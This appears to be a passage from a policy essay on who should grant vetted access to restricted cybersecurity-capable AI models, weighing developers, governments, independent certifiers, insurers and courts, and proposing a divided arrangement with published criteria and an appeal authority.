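RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse refused applicants have. Anthropic and OpenAI set their own tiers for cybersecurity. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria but warns applicants that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion only for activity that violates its policies, but it wrote those policies and decides who has broken them, and its published terms offer no appeal to anyone else.

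These decisions are worth a lot of money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on which models they can use.

Some applicants also compete with the developer, since many security companies sell products like Anthropic's Claude Security. Fortune (2026) reported that news of Mythos had alarmed the industry and lowered the share prices of companies including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. By October both were founding partners in Anthropic's infrastructure program. A rival outside that group needs Anthropic's approval for every product it wants to build on the restricted models, so it must tell a competitor what each product does and who uses it.

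Operational maturity is a convenient excuse for refusing a rival because an assessor who wants to find a lapse, such as an unclosed account, can usually find one in any organization. Drug makers have used safety restrictions to keep samples from competitors. Neither Axios nor RUSI accuses an AI company of doing the same, but an applicant who suspected it would have no way to find out.

The developer also has a reason to be too lenient, since it earns money from the customers it admits. If it decides who gets access, it may be too strict with competitors and too easy on big customers, and using the same scoring sheet for everyone could make both errors hard to notice.

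### What the developers can say for themselves

Anthropic blocks most cybersecurity work, and vetted access is an exception. If the law took away Anthropic's right to choose who gets that access, Anthropic might well stop granting it to anyone. Hospital A would then lose a tool, and Hospital B would still not have it.

Developers can also act much faster than anyone else. In June, Anthropic shut off two models in one evening. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents challenged the order in court, arguing that the agency had skipped required procedures and exceeded its powers, and the agency withdrew it that October.

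A developer knows its model better than any regulator does, and it can see how most customers use it. It is also responsible for what it sells. It would be odd to blame a developer when a careless customer's agent attacks a stranger but forbid the developer to turn careless customers away.

These are good reasons to let developers refuse customers, but weaker reasons to make developers the only judges of how a hospital is run, because an engineer can know a model well without knowing how the hospital handles departing contractors.

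Developers may have to share the work of checking applicants because there could be too many for them to handle alone. In September OpenAI had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces. SecurityBrief US reports that Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers may eventually need advanced cybersecurity tools. If 200,000 of them applied and each took four hours to check, the work would occupy about 400 people for a year. If each took 120 hours, which is what the Defense Department allows for assessing one small contractor, the work would occupy 12,000 people. A developer could do the four-hour checks itself but would need outside assessors for the 120-hour ones.

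So far Anthropic has rationed access partly by starting with the largest organizations. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* reports that for most of the partners added in June, an attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. This order is sensible when places are scarce, but it gives rural water systems low priority before anyone has checked how they manage logins.

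### What the law examines

Existing US rules on advanced models mainly concern the model itself. The executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers can let the government test a model's hacking abilities before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing of model releases. The White House said in August that it had finished the framework, but did not publish it, and the test used to decide which models are covered is classified.

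The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and it doesn't assess the organizations that will use the models it tests. Mythos might pass even if Hospital B couldn't manage it.

The government can still pressure developers through contracts, research funding and export controls. Campus Technology suggests that the framework may favor the largest companies, which already have security teams and contacts in Washington. On August 3 five Democratic senators asked which agencies would decide that a model was a risk to national security and how a developer could appeal. Developers want to know who decides and how to appeal, and customers they refuse want roughly the same.

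The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating how organizations use AI. It places duties on deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. Hospital B would struggle with several of these. The duties apply to organizations using a system, but the Act does not make meeting them a condition of getting one. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, before they took effect.

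The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems might not cover a hospital's security testing. AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, but the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. For now, the EU's stronger powers concern developers. RUSI contrasts the EU AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models, which rests on a published law, with the American framework's classified threshold.

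Another kind of law already tests the processes of some deployers, whether or not they use AI. American water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. Anthropic lets a critical-infrastructure operator with its own red team cite a sector security obligation as proof that it has a security program, and this duty would presumably qualify. Yet in 2024 the agency said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's basic requirements. The agency may have chosen systems it had doubts about, but a legal duty is still poor evidence of compliance. A smaller utility has no such duty to cite, even if it is very well run.

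### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and sees most traffic, but little of the customer's organization | Earns from admissions, may compete with applicants | Mostly to itself | Hours to weeks |
| Government | Has intelligence and can compel answers, but has few inspectors | Public safety, mixed with politics and trade | Courts, legislators, voters | Days in an emergency, years for a rule |
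| Independent certifier | Sees inside the organization, learns about the model secondhand | Depends on who pays | An accreditor, if it checks | Weeks or months |
| Insurers and courts | Claims records and evidence of past harm | Insurers avoid losses they would have to pay for | Contracts and appeals | Yearly renewals, or years of litigation |

The government is the only one of these decision-makers that voters can remove, and an unhappy applicant can take it to court. The lawsuit that stopped the water inspections slowed the agency, but it also made the agency answer for what its opponents saw as exceeding its powers. A security company turned away by Anthropic has no comparable argument under any statute. But accountability depends on publishing the rules. When the Commerce Department chose more than 100 organizations to regain access to Mythos in June, it published no criteria, so those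 left out had little to challenge.

Certifiers can be independent of both the developer and the applicant, but only if somebody else pays them. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, became far more honest when the factories they audited stopped choosing and paying them. Someone would still have to write the standard that certifiers apply.

The Congressional Research Service describes one way to do this that water companies and policymakers are considering. An independent organization would write cybersecurity standards for water systems, and the Environmental Protection Agency would oversee it. The electricity industry already works this way. The organization would know how a treatment plant runs, which Anthropic doesn't, and it would have no model to sell. The main danger is that its records would be valuable to a thief if utilities had to send it lists of their weaknesses. It could avoid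 that by recording only whether a utility had passed each check.

Insurers have money at stake and a record of what has gone wrong, but their interest is limited to the losses they cover. If a thief uses a hospital's login to attack a company abroad and nobody traces the login, the hospital's insurer pays nothing and has no reason to raise the premium. A malpractice insurer got Johns Hopkins to adopt a robotic-surgery policy but would have accepted any policy.

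Courts can make a developer or a deployer pay for harm to outsiders, and the prospect of paying may make both more careful. But courts are too slow to decide who gets access. Fred Taylor had his operation in 2008, and the ruling on Intuitive's duty to warn the hospital came in 2017. Liability also does little to deter a small town or a startup with no assets to lose.

Each decider is good at a different part of the job, so the work should be divided among them. The developer should decide how dangerous a model is and which harms the customer has to prevent, and should be free to suspend a login at once. A body that knows the industry should write the process standard. Independent assessors, paid from a common fund, should do the on-site examinations. A public authority should hear appeals under published rules, and courts and insurers should deal with harm after it happens.

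Suppose a small security company that competes with Claude Security applies for Mythos, and Anthropic refuses because of poor key management. Under the present arrangement, the company can reapply in a week. Under the divided arrangement, an assessor whom Anthropic didn't choose would check the company's key management against a standard that Anthropic didn't write. If the company met the standard and Anthropic still refused, the appeal authority could ask for another reason. Anthropic might have a good one, such as intelligence about the company's owners, which it could show the authority in private.

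The divided arrangement is also slower because it involves more parties, and a large company with lawyers will use an appeal process better than a rural utility will. The authority could partly offset these problems by deciding small cases from written submissions, without a fee, within two weeks.

It would also take time to set up, perhaps longer than the six or seven months that a restricted model stays ahead of open-weight ones. This delay matters less for a process standard than for a test of a model's abilities, because practices such as closing a contractor's account on the day the contractor leaves will be as useful with the models of 2028 as with Mythos 5.2. Until such bodies exist, developers will keep deciding alone. They could begin by publishing how many applicants they refuse, the size and country of those applicants, and the reasons for refusal.
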